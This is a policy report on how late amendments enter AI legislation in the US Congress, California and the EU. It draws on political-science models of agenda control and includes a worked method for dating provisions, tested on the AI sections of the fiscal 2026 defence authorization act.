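# Late changes to AI legislation and the procedures that keep them under scrutiny

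## How bills become law and where experts examine them

Legislators and their staff can change the wording of a bill, or proposed law, at many points between its introduction and final approval, but most opportunities for outside experts to examine it come early. Some provisions therefore become law without anyone having studied them in public. The problem is acute for legislation on artificial intelligence (AI), because its scope often depends on technical definitions and numbers that few legislators can judge without help.

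In this report, a late change is a substantive change made after the last open stage at which experts or affected people could examine the text. That stage varies by legislature. A consequential provision alters who is covered, what they must do, when the duty applies or who enforces it. Expert examination means recorded scrutiny of a provision's text or substance in a hearing, committee report, impact assessment, consultation or official advice. The scrutiny must be recorded because outsiders cannot later confirm that, for example, a phone call between a staff member and an engineer took place, even if it improved a clause.

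For any provision, then, there are three things to find out. When did it enter? Who examined it? What does it alter?

### The US Congress

Only a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate can introduce a federal bill, but lawyers in each chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel draft most of the statutory text. *The Congressional Bureaucracy*, Cross and Gluck's study based on interviews with congressional staff, puts these drafters' average tenure at about twice the twelve years typical at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Congress's research arm. Staff in members' political offices stay three years on average. The drafters work in confidence, so the public normally first sees the text when the bill is introduced. Their expertise is in statutes, so they can make a definition of "model" consistent throughout a bill without knowing whether it matches how companies build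 models.

The bill then goes to a committee, where most of the formal scrutiny takes place. The chair decides which bills the committee considers. At a hearing, invited witnesses from agencies, industry and interest groups make short oral statements, submit longer written ones and answer questions. But a bill can advance even if the committee has held no hearing on it or on the policy issue behind it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025).

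The committee then debates and amends the bill at a meeting called a markup, which is typically open to the public. The chair picks the starting text, which may be a new draft rather than the bill that witnesses discussed, and members may replace all of it. When the committee sends the resulting bill forward, it often includes a report with an explanation of the provisions, the recorded votes and a cost estimate.

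Several permanent offices advise members of Congress. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what significant bills would cost, and the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation estimate the effects on revenue. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch and studies how laws have worked in practice. Each chamber's parliamentarian advises on procedure. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) fielded more than 71,000 requests in fiscal year 2019, according to Cross and Gluck. Its general reports have been public since 2018, but its tailored memoranda stay confidential. None of these offices focuses mainly on technology. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment for that purpose in 1972 but closed it in 1995, and a science and technology team inside GAO now does similar work. A budget estimate cannot replace that work, because it can price a reporting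 duty accurately without showing whether the duty falls on the right companies.

On the House floor, most bills pass under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. Most other bills need a special rule, a resolution from the Rules Committee that sets the debate time and usually lists the amendments members may offer. The majority party holds nine of that committee's thirteen seats. A special rule can also change the text that the policy committee approved. These changes are set out in the Rules Committee's report and take effect as soon as the House adopts the rule.

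House amendments must normally be germane, meaning that they concern the subject of the bill. Senate amendments usually need not be. A provision attached to a bill on a different subject is called a rider. Riders are most likely to become law when attached to must-pass bills, such as annual defence and spending bills, whose failure would do so much harm that legislators expect them to pass. Riders have a similar advantage in an omnibus bill, which combines many separate measures under one final vote. The Senate's limits tighten only after it votes for cloture, which usually takes 60 senators. Further debate is then capped at 30 hours, and senators can offer only germane amendments that were filed in advance. Anyone can follow the floor debate in either chamber, but witnesses do not testify there.

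Both chambers must approve identical text. Usually the second chamber accepts the first chamber's bill. Otherwise, they trade amended versions or appoint a conference committee. An amended version may deal with a different topic from the original bill. In a conference committee, members work out a compromise through informal talks and formal meetings, and CRS analysts sometimes write the explanatory statement that accompanies it. No new hearing is required, and members can accept or reject the conference report but cannot amend it.

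The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and cannot edit it. The text may still change after enactment, when the Office of the Law Revision Counsel fits the new statute into the US Code. Cross and Gluck describe its staff rearranging sections, tidying language and moving enacted text into notes.

### A state legislature: California

State legislatures follow the same outline with local differences. California is a useful example because its 2025 law on the most capable AI models, SB 53, has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (Ziosi et al., *Trust but Verify*, 2026).

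In California, a legislator sends an idea to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, which drafts the bill. The legislature must then wait 30 days before acting on any bill except the Budget Bill, though a rule waiver can shorten the wait. The California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process* describes this as a period for public comment. Policy committees hear the bill next, and the California State Capitol Museum lists the author, citizens, experts and lobbyists among those who testify. A written analysis published before the hearing describes how the bill would affect current law and typically names its supporters and opponents. Members get another analysis before the floor vote, covering the bill as it stands after committee. Other states offer similar help. In Wisconsin, for example, legislative service agencies research bills while they are in committee.

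Bills that cost money must also pass an appropriations committee. If the cost reaches a threshold ($150,000 in the Assembly, and between $50,000 and $150,000 in the Senate), the bill generally goes onto the "suspense file". Twice a year, the committees announce their decisions on hundreds of these bills in rapid succession. They often amend the bills they advance. The California Budget & Policy Center, a research group, observes that chairs typically give no public reason for advancing some bills and holding others.

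A suspense-file amendment made in the first house is still early, because the second house will send the bill through its own policy committees. An amendment made in the second house is late, because the only votes left are a floor vote there and a "concurrence" vote in the first house. If the first house refuses to concur, three senators and three Assembly members try to settle the text. The governor can sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned. California also changes its laws through budget "trailer bills", which follow separate rules and deadlines and sometimes involve different decision-makers.

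### The European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the right to propose almost all EU laws and writes the first text. Its departments do much of the expert work before any legislator votes. They consult interested groups and the public, and they may prepare an impact assessment, an official analysis of a proposal's options, costs and effects. *How EU policy is decided* (European Union) presents this assessment as a normal step before a new initiative, but a Northern Ireland Assembly briefing on EU law-making (2024) says only that the Commission "may" carry one out. It is therefore safer not to assume that a particular law had one.

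The proposal goes to the European Parliament and to the Council, which represents the national governments. National parliaments also receive it and, where appropriate, so do two advisory bodies, the European Economic and Social Committee and the Committee of the Regions. In the Council, a working party of national experts handles technical points and Coreper, a committee of ambassadors, handles political ones, as the Council of the EU explains in *The ordinary legislative procedure*. The Council may agree an early political position, its "general approach", which outsiders can read once the Council releases it. In the Parliament, a lead committee appoints one member, the rapporteur, to draft its report. Each of the other political groups names a shadow rapporteur to coordinate its amendments.

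The European Parliament and the Council can both amend the proposal at first reading, which has no time limit. At second reading each has three months, extendable by one, and the Parliament needs an absolute majority of its members (361 of 720) to change the text. A conciliation committee handles any remaining disagreement, but few laws reach that stage. The Parliament reports that in its ninth term, from 2019 to 2024, every file under this procedure closed at first reading or early in the second. Such agreements are usually reached in trilogues, which are closed negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission over a final text. The Parliament and the Council must then formally approve the text, and no president can veto it.

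Experts attend some trilogue meetings, so they may have examined a clause that first appears there, but the public will not have seen them do so. An impact assessment that predates the proposal also cannot have covered an option that nobody had yet suggested.

### Four combinations of timing and scrutiny

In all three systems, a bill's text can still be changed after the routine opportunities to examine it have passed. Even so, when a provision was added doesn't determine whether anyone examined it, so there are four possible combinations of early or late and examined or unexamined. The example clauses below all belong to one imaginary federal bill.

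- Early and examined: "A developer shall report a serious incident within 15 days." The clause is in the bill as introduced, and two security researchers testify about the deadline.
- Early but unexamined: "The Director may exempt any developer by order." This too is in the introduced bill, but no witness, analyst or committee report mentions it.
- Late but examined: "'Serious incident' includes theft of a model's weights", the weights being the learned numbers that make a model work. A senator adds the sentence on the floor, taking it from an older bill that had its own hearing.
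- Late and unexamined: "No state may enforce its own law on AI incidents." The sentence first appears in the conference report, the night before the vote. Its effect is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

Lateness is a reason to examine a provision more closely, but it is weak evidence of whether the provision is good. A reader who checked only dates would not question the Director's exemption power, yet deleting that power on the last day would be a late change and quite possibly an improvement. The theft clause raises a different problem, because the older hearing counts only if it dealt with the same substance. Testimony about theft as a crime is of little use in judging theft as a trigger for reports.

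### Why small edits matter in AI bills

Several AI rules define their scope by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers write these thresholds as powers of ten, so raising the exponent by one makes the threshold ten times higher.

Suppose a bill requires safety reports from any company that "trains from the start" a model using more than 10²⁶ operations in total and releases it on or after 1 January 2028. The table shows how the bill would apply to four invented companies, first as written and then with three edits made one at a time.

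| Company and model | As introduced | "From the start" deleted | 10²⁶ becomes 10²⁵ | Date becomes 1 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder: own model, 3 × 10²⁶ operations, released March 2028 | In | In | In | In |
| Birch: own model, 4 × 10²⁵ operations, released March 2028 | Out | Out | In | Out |
| Cedar: further training of another firm's model, 2 × 10²⁶ operations in all, released March 2028 | Out | In | Out | Out |
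| Dogwood: own model, 2 × 10²⁶ operations, released October 2027 | Out | Out | Out | In |

Each edit doubles the number of companies the bill covers, and each adds a different company. Moving the date to 2029 instead would leave all four models outside the bill.

The digit can greatly change how many real models a law covers. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and only two exceeded 10²⁶. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above the lower threshold and 81 above the higher one, with wide ranges of 103 to 306 and 45 to 148. Lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would thus have multiplied coverage about fifteenfold in 2025 and would roughly double it by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning warn that the counts do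 not translate directly into models under a given law, because a law might cover firms that modify someone else's model, like Cedar, and exclude models sold only in other countries.

Legislators lack a settled picture of where today's leading models fall relative to compute thresholds. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports his argument that a 10²⁶ threshold on its own could therefore miss capable models. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold could burden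 smaller developers and places it about 100 times below the compute of leading models, according to EconoTimes in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure weakens that comparison, since some frontier models are evidently much closer to the threshold. The concern about cost remains, because a lower threshold covers more models and some of their developers may be small.

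The word "training" is open to the same kind of edit. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) distinguishes pretraining, in which a model learns from text, from a second stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and write code. Anthropic's figure includes both stages, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that links to McCandlish's clarification. If the definition counted only pretraining, a model could fall below the threshold even though the number in the bill stayed the same.

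AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. If an amendment changes one digit of a bill's compute threshold on the last night of a session, legislators cannot look up which additional companies the bill would cover. They have to ask the companies, or specialists who have time to make an estimate.

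## Why majorities accept provisions they have not examined

A legislator may vote for a bill despite disliking parts of it, because she prefers the whole text to what will happen if it fails. Political scientists have modelled that choice since the 1970s, and their models give a fairly good idea of which bills will attract late additions.

### Take it or leave it

The basic model comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), in which Romer and Rosenthal imagined a school board or highway department that puts a budget to a local referendum. Voters can approve or reject the budget but cannot propose their own. If they reject it, a fall-back that the proposer does not control takes effect, such as last year's spending or no spending at all. Romer and Rosenthal called the proposer the agenda setter and the fall-back the status quo.

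In the simplest version, every possible policy is a point on a line, and each voter wants the result to land as near as possible to a favourite point. If the voters stand in order of their favourite points, the one in the middle, the median voter, decides a majority vote. Let m be her favourite point, q the status quo and x the proposal. She votes yes whenever the proposal is no further from her favourite than the status quo is:

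|x − m| ≤ |q − m|

The setter picks whichever point in that range suits the setter best, and it may be a long way from m.

Suppose a legislature is deciding the annual budget of an office that tests AI models. The median member wants to spend $50 million. The committee that writes the bill wants as much as it can get, and nobody else can amend the bill.

| Budget if the bill fails | Budgets the median member accepts | Budget the committee proposes |
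|---|---|---|
| $45 million | $45–55 million | $55 million |
| $30 million | $30–70 million | $70 million |
| Nothing | $0–100 million | $100 million |

The median member wants $50 million in every row. In the last row, she approves $100 million because she considers it no worse than closing the office. If the fall-back were $60 million, already more than she wants, she would reject any increase the committee proposed.

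Romer and Rosenthal used a bridge as an illustration. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will agree to pay for a new one, although the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, a majority approves a replacement that every voter thinks too expensive. They proposed testing their model in Oregon, where a school district's fall-back budget depended on its spending in 1916. The model predicts that, other things equal, districts that spent little in 1916 should spend more later. They also warned that a reform before Congress, which would have made agencies justify their programmes' budgets from zero, could push spending up, because an agency whose programme nobody dares to close would gain from the threat of a zero budget.

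The median member will accept a wide range of texts for a must-pass bill because the outcome if it fails is very bad. The agenda setter can therefore propose a bigger budget or add a rider.

The 1978 model assumes a single vote, no deals between voters and no doubt about what anyone wants. Romer and Rosenthal accepted that legislatures offer more chances to bargain and to write alternatives. But two later results that drop some of these assumptions give the setter even more power. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) lets the setter make a new proposal after each vote. In many settings, including those where members divide up benefits, the setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the original status quo.

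Lupia (1992) studied referendum voters who are unsure what a proposal would do. He found that, under some conditions, any uncertainty leaves them choosing between the status quo and the proposer's favourite policy. Informed voters would reject a proposal that went too far, so the proposer has to moderate it. If voters cannot tell how far it goes, the proposer gains nothing by moderating it. A legislator voting on a conference report they have not read is in much the same position as these uncertain voters.

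### The price of a majority

A second line of theory concerns how many members the setter has to satisfy and how little it can offer them. In *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989), Baron and Ferejohn modelled a chamber of n members dividing a fixed sum. A member chosen at random proposes a split. Under a closed rule, which bars amendments, the chamber votes on it at once. If the split fails, a proposer is again chosen at random, but the delay makes the sum worth less. A dollar in the next round is worth only δ dollars today, where δ is between 0 and 1.

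A member who votes no has the same prospects in the next round as everyone else. On average she can expect 1/n of the sum, which is worth δ/n to her now, so she will vote for any split that gives her at least δ/n. The proposer needs (n − 1)/2 votes besides their own. They pay that many members δ/n each, give the rest nothing, and keep

1 − δ(n − 1)/2n

In a chamber of 101, the proposer needs 50 partners and gives the other 50 members nothing. If a round of delay doesn't reduce the sum's value (δ = 1), each partner gets about 1% of the sum and the proposer keeps 50.5%. If the delay reduces the value by a fifth (δ = 0.8), each partner gets 0.8% and the proposer keeps 60.4%. If it halves the value, the proposer keeps 75.2%.

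The proposer's share is larger in a small chamber, where the proposer has to share benefits with fewer partners, and when members are impatient. Members become less patient as a deadline approaches. A legislator who would have held out for a hearing on her own clause in March may accept a line in the summary in the last week of December.

Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) tested the model in an experiment. Proposers took more than their partners whether or not amendments were allowed. Shares were more equal when amendments were allowed, but agreement took longer. The results also differed from the model's figures in important ways, so the 60.4% figure illustrates how the share moves but does not predict it for any real chamber.

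### The advantage of acting last

Most bills are open to amendment at some stage, yet the whole chamber often leaves a committee's bill alone even when it could rewrite it. Shepsle and Weingast (1987) argued in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* that members do this mostly in response to a threat, although members usually describe it as deference to colleagues who know the subject.

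A committee that can only write the first draft is in a weak position. It can refuse to send a bill forward, but once it sends one, the chamber may amend it until the committee would rather have had no bill. The committee's position is stronger if it also acts near the end. In the 1980s nearly all major bills went to conference committees, whose members came mostly from the committees that had written the bills.

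Suppose a committee sends the chamber a bill that requires AI developers to report serious incidents. Most of the chamber would like to add heavy fines, but the committee would rather have no law than a law with fines, and its members will let the bill die in conference if the fines are added. A legislator who likes fines but would accept reporting without them therefore has a good reason to vote against the fines.

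Moving last also lets conferees write new text. Both chambers must prefer their agreement to the status quo, but many texts usually meet that condition, and the conferees choose among them. Each chamber then votes yes or no. Shepsle and Weingast pointed out that a majority in each chamber may want to change the agreed text in the same direction and still be unable to, because the conferees would block the change.

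Their data show that committees tightly controlled this stage. In conferences on ordinary legislation from 1981 to 1983, people from outside the responsible committees made up less than 1% of the House's conferees and about 1% of the Senate's. In a sample of 27 conferences, members of the subcommittee that had handled the bill held about 90% of the House seats and nearly 80% of the Senate seats. The public couldn't watch much of the bargaining, but at least the people adding late text had worked on the subject.

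Krehbiel replied within months, in an exchange published as *Why are Congressional Committees Powerful?* (Krehbiel, Shepsle and Weingast, 1987). He argued that the chambers had always been able to get around the committees' veto and that they constrained committees closely. Conferences have since become scarce. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *114th Congress* counted only six conference reports adopted between January 2015 and the end of September 2016, and a commentary from the law firm Steptoe (2026) describes conferences as rare. Party leaders now more often write the final text, together with whichever committee heads they consult, and no rule guarantees that the specialists take part.

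### Large packages and what members know

*Hitching a Ride* (Krutz 2001) describes a typical omnibus bill as a nucleus with attachments. The nucleus, often a budget, has wide support and draws nearly all the debate. Leaders then add measures that would probably fail alone, and busy members give these additions little attention. When asked whether he knew what was in a 1998 spending package, Senator Robert Byrd answered that only God did. Senator John McCain complained that members could see the text only on the day before the final vote, in pieces scattered around a cloakroom.

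Krutz traced 3,190 bills that Congress considered seriously between 1979 and 1994 and found that 16% had been attached to an omnibus bill. Nearly every omnibus bill he identified became law, so leaders sometimes used them to pass measures that had stalled in Congress or faced a veto. Funding for international development banks had failed several times before leaders put it into a budget bill in the early 1980s. Ronald Reagan wanted to abolish the Small Business Administration and threatened to veto a bill renewing it, so leaders put the renewal into a package that he wanted for other reasons, and he signed it.

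Both parties have used the method, sometimes on the same subject. Democrats put environmental protections into omnibus bills in the 1980s and early 1990s, and after 1995 Republicans used omnibus bills to move environmental policy the other way. But members can remove leaders who abuse the method, and presidents can veto the resulting bills. Krutz also found that very prominent measures were unlikely to be attached, so the provisions that pass this way are likely to be ones that few people are watching.

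A bill's size is only one way leaders can limit what members know. Curry's *Information Control* (2011), based on 30 interviews and data on important House bills from 2001 to 2008, found that leaders also withhold the text or call votes at short notice. They do so most for their own priorities and for bills that outside groups might influence heavily.

His opening example is the economic stimulus of 2009. Negotiators filed the final text at about 10.30 p.m. on 12 February. It was 175,000 words long, more than 60,000 words longer than the version the House had first passed about two weeks before. Debate began 13 hours after the filing, and the House had approved the bill by 3 p.m. Reading the text once at 200 words a minute takes about 14 and a half hours.

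More time would have helped only up to a point. In *To Be Effective Legislators, Members of Congress Need Expert Resources* (2015), Curry noted that most members lack the technical knowledge to see what a provision would do even after reading it. They turn to their leaders, whose House offices employed almost nine times as many people in 2009 as in 1979. The leaders' summaries are useful but selective. According to Curry's *Legislating in the Dark*, control of information lets leaders emphasise some items and obscure others.

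Members also take cues from specialists. *Good Intentions*, a law review article, describes how specialists' reports guide colleagues who do not follow the subject. But a committee report cannot explain a provision added after the committee finished its work. Losing that explanation matters because legislators respond to information. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* reports a field experiment in a state legislature in which briefings on bills raised the number of cosponsors by 60% over the usual rate. One bill that received critical coverage lost both cosponsors and votes.

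### A reasonable vote for an unread rider

Even careful legislators can accept provisions they have not examined. For example, a member of the House may have to vote on a 1,000-page spending bill on the day that government funding runs out. She may have heard that the bill contains a rider changing who enforces a federal AI law, but neither she nor anyone she trusts has read the rider.

A House member might think there is a one in ten chance that a rider in a funding bill is a bad mistake that would cost her district $100 million over the years, and otherwise expect it to do no harm. The expected harm is therefore $10 million. If the House rejected the bill, funding would lapse for a week while leaders produced a new version, which would cost her district $20 million. She should vote yes even if she were certain that the new version would leave the rider out, because the lapse would cost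 her district more than the rider's expected harm.

More generally, let D be the cost of delay, H the harm a bad rider would do, p the chance that the rider is bad and r the chance that rejecting the bill gets rid of it. Voting yes makes sense when

r × p × H < D

With her figures, and with removal certain, she should accept any rider she thinks is less than 20% likely to be bad. If the lapse would cost $60 million, the limit rises to 60%. As in Romer and Rosenthal's result, a worse status quo gives the person who writes the bill more latitude.

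The vote is sensible, but it results from a poor process. If a specialist could tell her before the vote whether the rider was bad, she would still vote yes nine times in ten. The tenth time she would vote no and save her district $80 million, after subtracting the cost of the delay. The answer is therefore worth $8 million to her on average, while one day without funding costs less than $3 million. Waiting a day to find out would be better than either approving the bill tonight or rejecting it without knowing, but a single yes-or-no vote before midnight doesn't allow it.

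A House member has a weak incentive to read the rider herself. Her vote is one of 435 and will rarely decide the outcome, so she would do all the work of reading while most of the benefit went to other people. Every other member can reason the same way.

Her reasoning has two weak points. The first is the figure of one in ten, because riders are not added at random. Whoever added this one probably knew what it did, and a clause that appears overnight without explanation deserves more suspicion than an average clause. The second is that she has counted only one rider. If there were three, each with an expected harm of $10 million, the total would be $30 million, which is more than the delay would cost, and she ought to vote no. But she will still vote yes if she has heard of only one of them.

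### The case for packages

Many people who study Congress, including Krutz, think that packages do more good than harm. The main argument is that packages let legislators trade votes. Suppose that repairing a harbour is worth 10 to one legislator, Ames, and costs Boyle and Cruz 3 each, while repairing a dam is worth 10 to Boyle and costs Ames and Cruz 3 each. Either project alone loses by two votes to one. Together, they leave Ames and Boyle each 7 better off and Cruz 6 worse off, so the package passes and the three gain 8 in total.

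Such a trade can also leave the group worse off. If each project costs the others 8 instead of 3, Ames and Boyle still gain 2 each and pass the package, but Cruz loses 16, so the three together are 12 worse off. The final vote is two to one in both cases, so telling a useful trade from a harmful one requires knowing what each part does.

In *Just How Unorthodox?*, Reynolds and Hanson (2023) offer evidence that somebody usually knows what such provisions contain. They interviewed ten people involved in omnibus spending bills and examined non-spending measures added to those bills from 2007 to 2016. These add-ons had received less formal scrutiny than other important laws, but 94% had an earlier counterpart as a separate bill. Staff said that leaders rarely included one unless the responsible committee had cleared it. The leading Democrat and Republican on the relevant committee in each chamber,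 known as the Four Corners, also had to agree.

Many add-ons dealt with small problems that could not get through the ordinary process. For example, some Louisiana homeowners lacked clear title to their houses because of a nineteenth-century surveying error. One committee aide described checking maps and talking to agency staff before agreeing to anything, and thought this could be as thorough as a hearing. Staff also have a selfish reason to be careful, since a faulty provision embarrasses the committee's chair.

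This is good evidence that private review happens, though most of it comes from the reviewers themselves. It is also weakest for the provisions that carry the most risk. Reynolds and Hanson looked for add-ons recognisable as bills in their own right. They did not study policy riders on the spending measures, and their manual search skipped the general provisions, where a one-sentence clause on AI could easily sit. The interviews also describe bargaining over partisan items. Each of the Four Corners joins the deal on condition that it includes something the others may dislike, and the others soften what they can.

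Lee (2019), in *Congressional Transparency*, urged a House committee to be cautious about opening more of Congress's work to public view. Staff told Curry and Lee in interviews that closed talks appeal to negotiators because, in public sessions, partisans on both sides attack any compromise before it is finished and lobbyists can follow every step. Party leaders can also trade across subjects, while a committee has to stay within its own.

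Curry and Lee then tested whether departing from the usual procedure makes laws more partisan. They traced 621 important laws enacted between 1987 and 2016 and separately scored how far committees had developed each bill in the traditional way, with hearings and reports, and how open the floor stage had been. The committee score had almost no relationship with whether the final vote split along party lines, but laws that passed under more closed floor procedures were more likely to split the parties. Even among the most irregular cases, only 56% in the House and 52% in the Senate passed on a party vote. The Congressional Research Service's *The "Regular Order"* likewise concludes that either kind of procedure can produce partisan or bipartisan laws.

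That seriously weakens the claim that irregular procedure causes party conflict. It has less bearing on unexamined provisions, because the study measured who voted for a law, not whether its clauses worked. A clause that nobody has read can pass with votes from both parties, perhaps more easily than one that somebody has read and disliked. The sample also includes only bills that became law, and leaders often choose irregular procedure because a bill is already in trouble. Comparing finished laws therefore cannot show how the same bill would have fared with a hearing.

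Curry's 2019 article, *Knowledge, Expertise, and Committee Power in the Contemporary Congress*, argues that the traditional procedures cannot explain committees' present influence, since those procedures have eroded. Members still follow committee experts when they vote. A Washington Monthly review of his book *Legislating in the Dark* concludes from it that deliberation and partisan efficiency conflict, and that Congress has probably gone too far towards efficiency. The two positions are compatible if private review works well for provisions that go through the experts and the danger lies in provisions that do not.

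### Signs that a bill will attract late additions

Outsiders can usually see the conditions that shape a legislator's patience and her guess about a rider some weeks ahead, though they can't observe the patience or the guess itself.

- A deadline is close. Funding, a legal power or the session itself is about to expire, and members who might have held out for changes will settle for less.
- Failure would be costly. It helps to ask what would happen on the morning after a no vote. If the legislature can easily extend current funding for a week, failure costs little and there is less room for riders.
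- There will be one final vote, with no amendments and no separate votes on parts of the bill. A member who objects to one clause then has to oppose everything else too.
- Few people hold the full text. Members are working from summaries, and the committee that knows the subject cannot say whether it has seen the latest version.

A short deadline and a single vote on a major bill together give an agenda setter room to add provisions, and people with a provision to place look for that combination. Short deadlines on minor bills are common, and many bills that get a single vote are harmless. One Senate leadership aide told Reynolds and Hanson that twenty years earlier he would have planned for committee, the floor or conference, but now he planned to win at the eleventh hour. Backers of a moratorium on state AI laws took the same approach in 2025, first with a budget bill and then with the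 annual defence bill.

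## Dating a provision and finding out who examined it

When an unfamiliar clause appears in the final text of a bill, its supporters tend to say it has been around for years, while its opponents say nobody had seen it before. Public records can usually settle the question, but searching them takes some care because legislators renumber sections, paste old text into new bills and sometimes reuse a bill that began on another subject.

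### The procedure

1. Collect every published version of the bill, including committee drafts and any text that a committee substituted for the original. Note the day on which the public could first read each version, which may be later than the vote on it.
2. Pick out the operative words, meaning the ones that create the duty, power or exemption, and find the first version that contains them. Five or six unusual words in a row work better than a section heading. Numbers need several searches. A compute threshold may appear as "10^26", as "10 to the 26th power" or, if copying has flattened the superscript, as "1026".
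3. Look for the same idea in different words, in the other chamber's text and in separate bills from this session and the last few. Write down two dates, one for the idea and one for the wording that became law.
4. List the hearings, committee reports, impact assessments, consultations and official advice on the subject. Beside each, note which version the examiner was looking at. An AI expert's name on the witness list does not show that anyone discussed the provision.
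5. Record what the provision alters in coverage, duties, timing or enforcement. Then compare the final wording with the examined wording on those same points.
6. Decide whether the provision is early or late, and examined or unexamined. If an old section has acquired a new part, treat the two separately. A reporting duty that had a hearing in March may gain an exemption in December, in which case the duty is early and examined while the exemption is late and, as far as anyone can tell, unexamined.

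A search that finds no record of anyone examining a provision is also worth keeping, along with a list of the places searched. Without that list, readers can't tell whether nobody examined the provision or the search was incomplete.

### Where the records are

| | US Congress | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of the text | Congress.gov; committee prints on govinfo; House Rules Committee website | EUR-Lex; the Parliament's Legislative Observatory; the Council's document register | California Legislative Information |
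| Amendments | Congressional Record; Rules Committee reports | Committee and plenary amendments; the Council's general approach; trilogue documents | Dated amended versions of the bill |
| Examination | Hearing transcripts; committee reports; cost estimates | Impact assessment; replies on the Commission's "Have your say" site; opinions of the advisory committees | Committee and floor analyses; hearing recordings |
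| Account of the final deal | Joint explanatory statement | Fourth column of the trilogue table | Analysis for the concurrence vote |

The trilogue table is the most useful EU record. Negotiators set out the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's position and the Council's position side by side, with the compromise in a fourth column. If a phrase appears only in that column, it entered during the trilogue. The institutions do not always publish the table while talks are under way, so a researcher may have to request it.

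California makes the fourth step easier than Congress does. Committee analyses there normally give the date of the bill version they cover, and the state's website can compare two versions.

Software can speed up the search for earlier bills, but it misses some matches. GovTrack, a website that follows Congress, connects a bill to an enacted law if about a third of the bill's provisions ended up in the law, according to Free Government Information's *How a complex network of bills becomes a law*. It would therefore miss a single clause taken from a long bill. Bill Sponsor, the tracking site that published *Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery and National Defense Authorization Act*, finds only sections that match word for word, so it would miss a section in which only a deadline had changed.

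### The defence act for fiscal 2026

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy for the US military each year. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen provisions related to AI in the fiscal 2026 act. That act's history is complicated enough to test the procedure properly.

The dates come from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). Leaders of the House Armed Services Committee released draft text on 11 July 2025. The committee marked it up on 15 July and reported the bill, H.R. 3838, on 19 August. The House passed it on 10 September. The Senate committee voted on 9 July and reported its own bill, S. 2296, on 15 July, and the Senate passed its version on 9 October. Leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated an agreement without a conference committee and released it on 8 December. The House approved it on 10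 December, the Senate approved it on 17 December, and the president signed it on 18 December.

The bill number can mislead anyone trying to date a provision. The negotiators wrote their agreement as an amendment to S. 1071, an unrelated bill that the Senate had already passed. The Congressional Record (2025) shows that on the day of the House vote, the presiding officer still read out the bill's old title, which concerned moving the remains of Fernando V. Cota out of a national cemetery in Texas. Anyone who looked only at earlier versions of S. 1071 would find the cemetery bill and wrongly conclude that Congress wrote every AI provision in December. The useful comparison is with H.R. 3838 and S. 2296, though H.R. 3838 also needs care because it began in June as a bill on defence purchasing.

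Section numbers are no more reliable. House section 1512, on AI in cybersecurity training, became section 1515 of the act. The act's section 1512, on the security of AI systems, corresponds to House section 1531, while the act's section 1531 covers computing infrastructure. Page numbers are even less reliable. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) counts 1,259 pages in the act, while WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* puts it at more than 3,000.

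The sample below covers all eight sections linked to AI in the act's cybersecurity and AI subtitles, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Information on their origins comes mostly from the law firm K&L Gates' *Artificial Intelligence Provisions In The Fiscal Year 2026 House And Senate* (2025), which summarised the two committee bills before the final negotiation. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied on the bill, adds a House source for section 1535.

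| Section of the act | Subject | Earlier counterpart | Public by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Security policy for the department's AI systems | House 1531 | 19 August 2025 |
| 1513 | Security standards for AI the department buys | Senate 1627 | 15 July 2025 |
| 1515 | AI in cybersecurity training | House 1512 | 19 August 2025 |
| 1531 | Energy needs of data centres on military bases | Not established | Not established |
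| 1532 | Ban on DeepSeek and certain other foreign AI | Senate 1628 | 15 July 2025 |
| 1533 | Framework for assessing AI models | Senate 1623 | 15 July 2025 |
| 1534 | Isolated environments for testing AI | Senate 1622 | 15 July 2025 |
| 1535 | Steering committee on future AI | Senate 1626 and House 235 | 15 July 2025 |

Two of the eight sections came from the House text, four from the Senate text and one from both, so none of those seven first appeared in the final negotiation. The origin of the eighth, section 1531, is unresolved because K&L Gates mentions nothing like it. The firm's summary covers every Senate section from 1621 to 1629 except 1625, so Senate section 1625 is the obvious place to look next. If section 1531 is new, one of the eight sections first appeared in the final negotiation; otherwise, none did.

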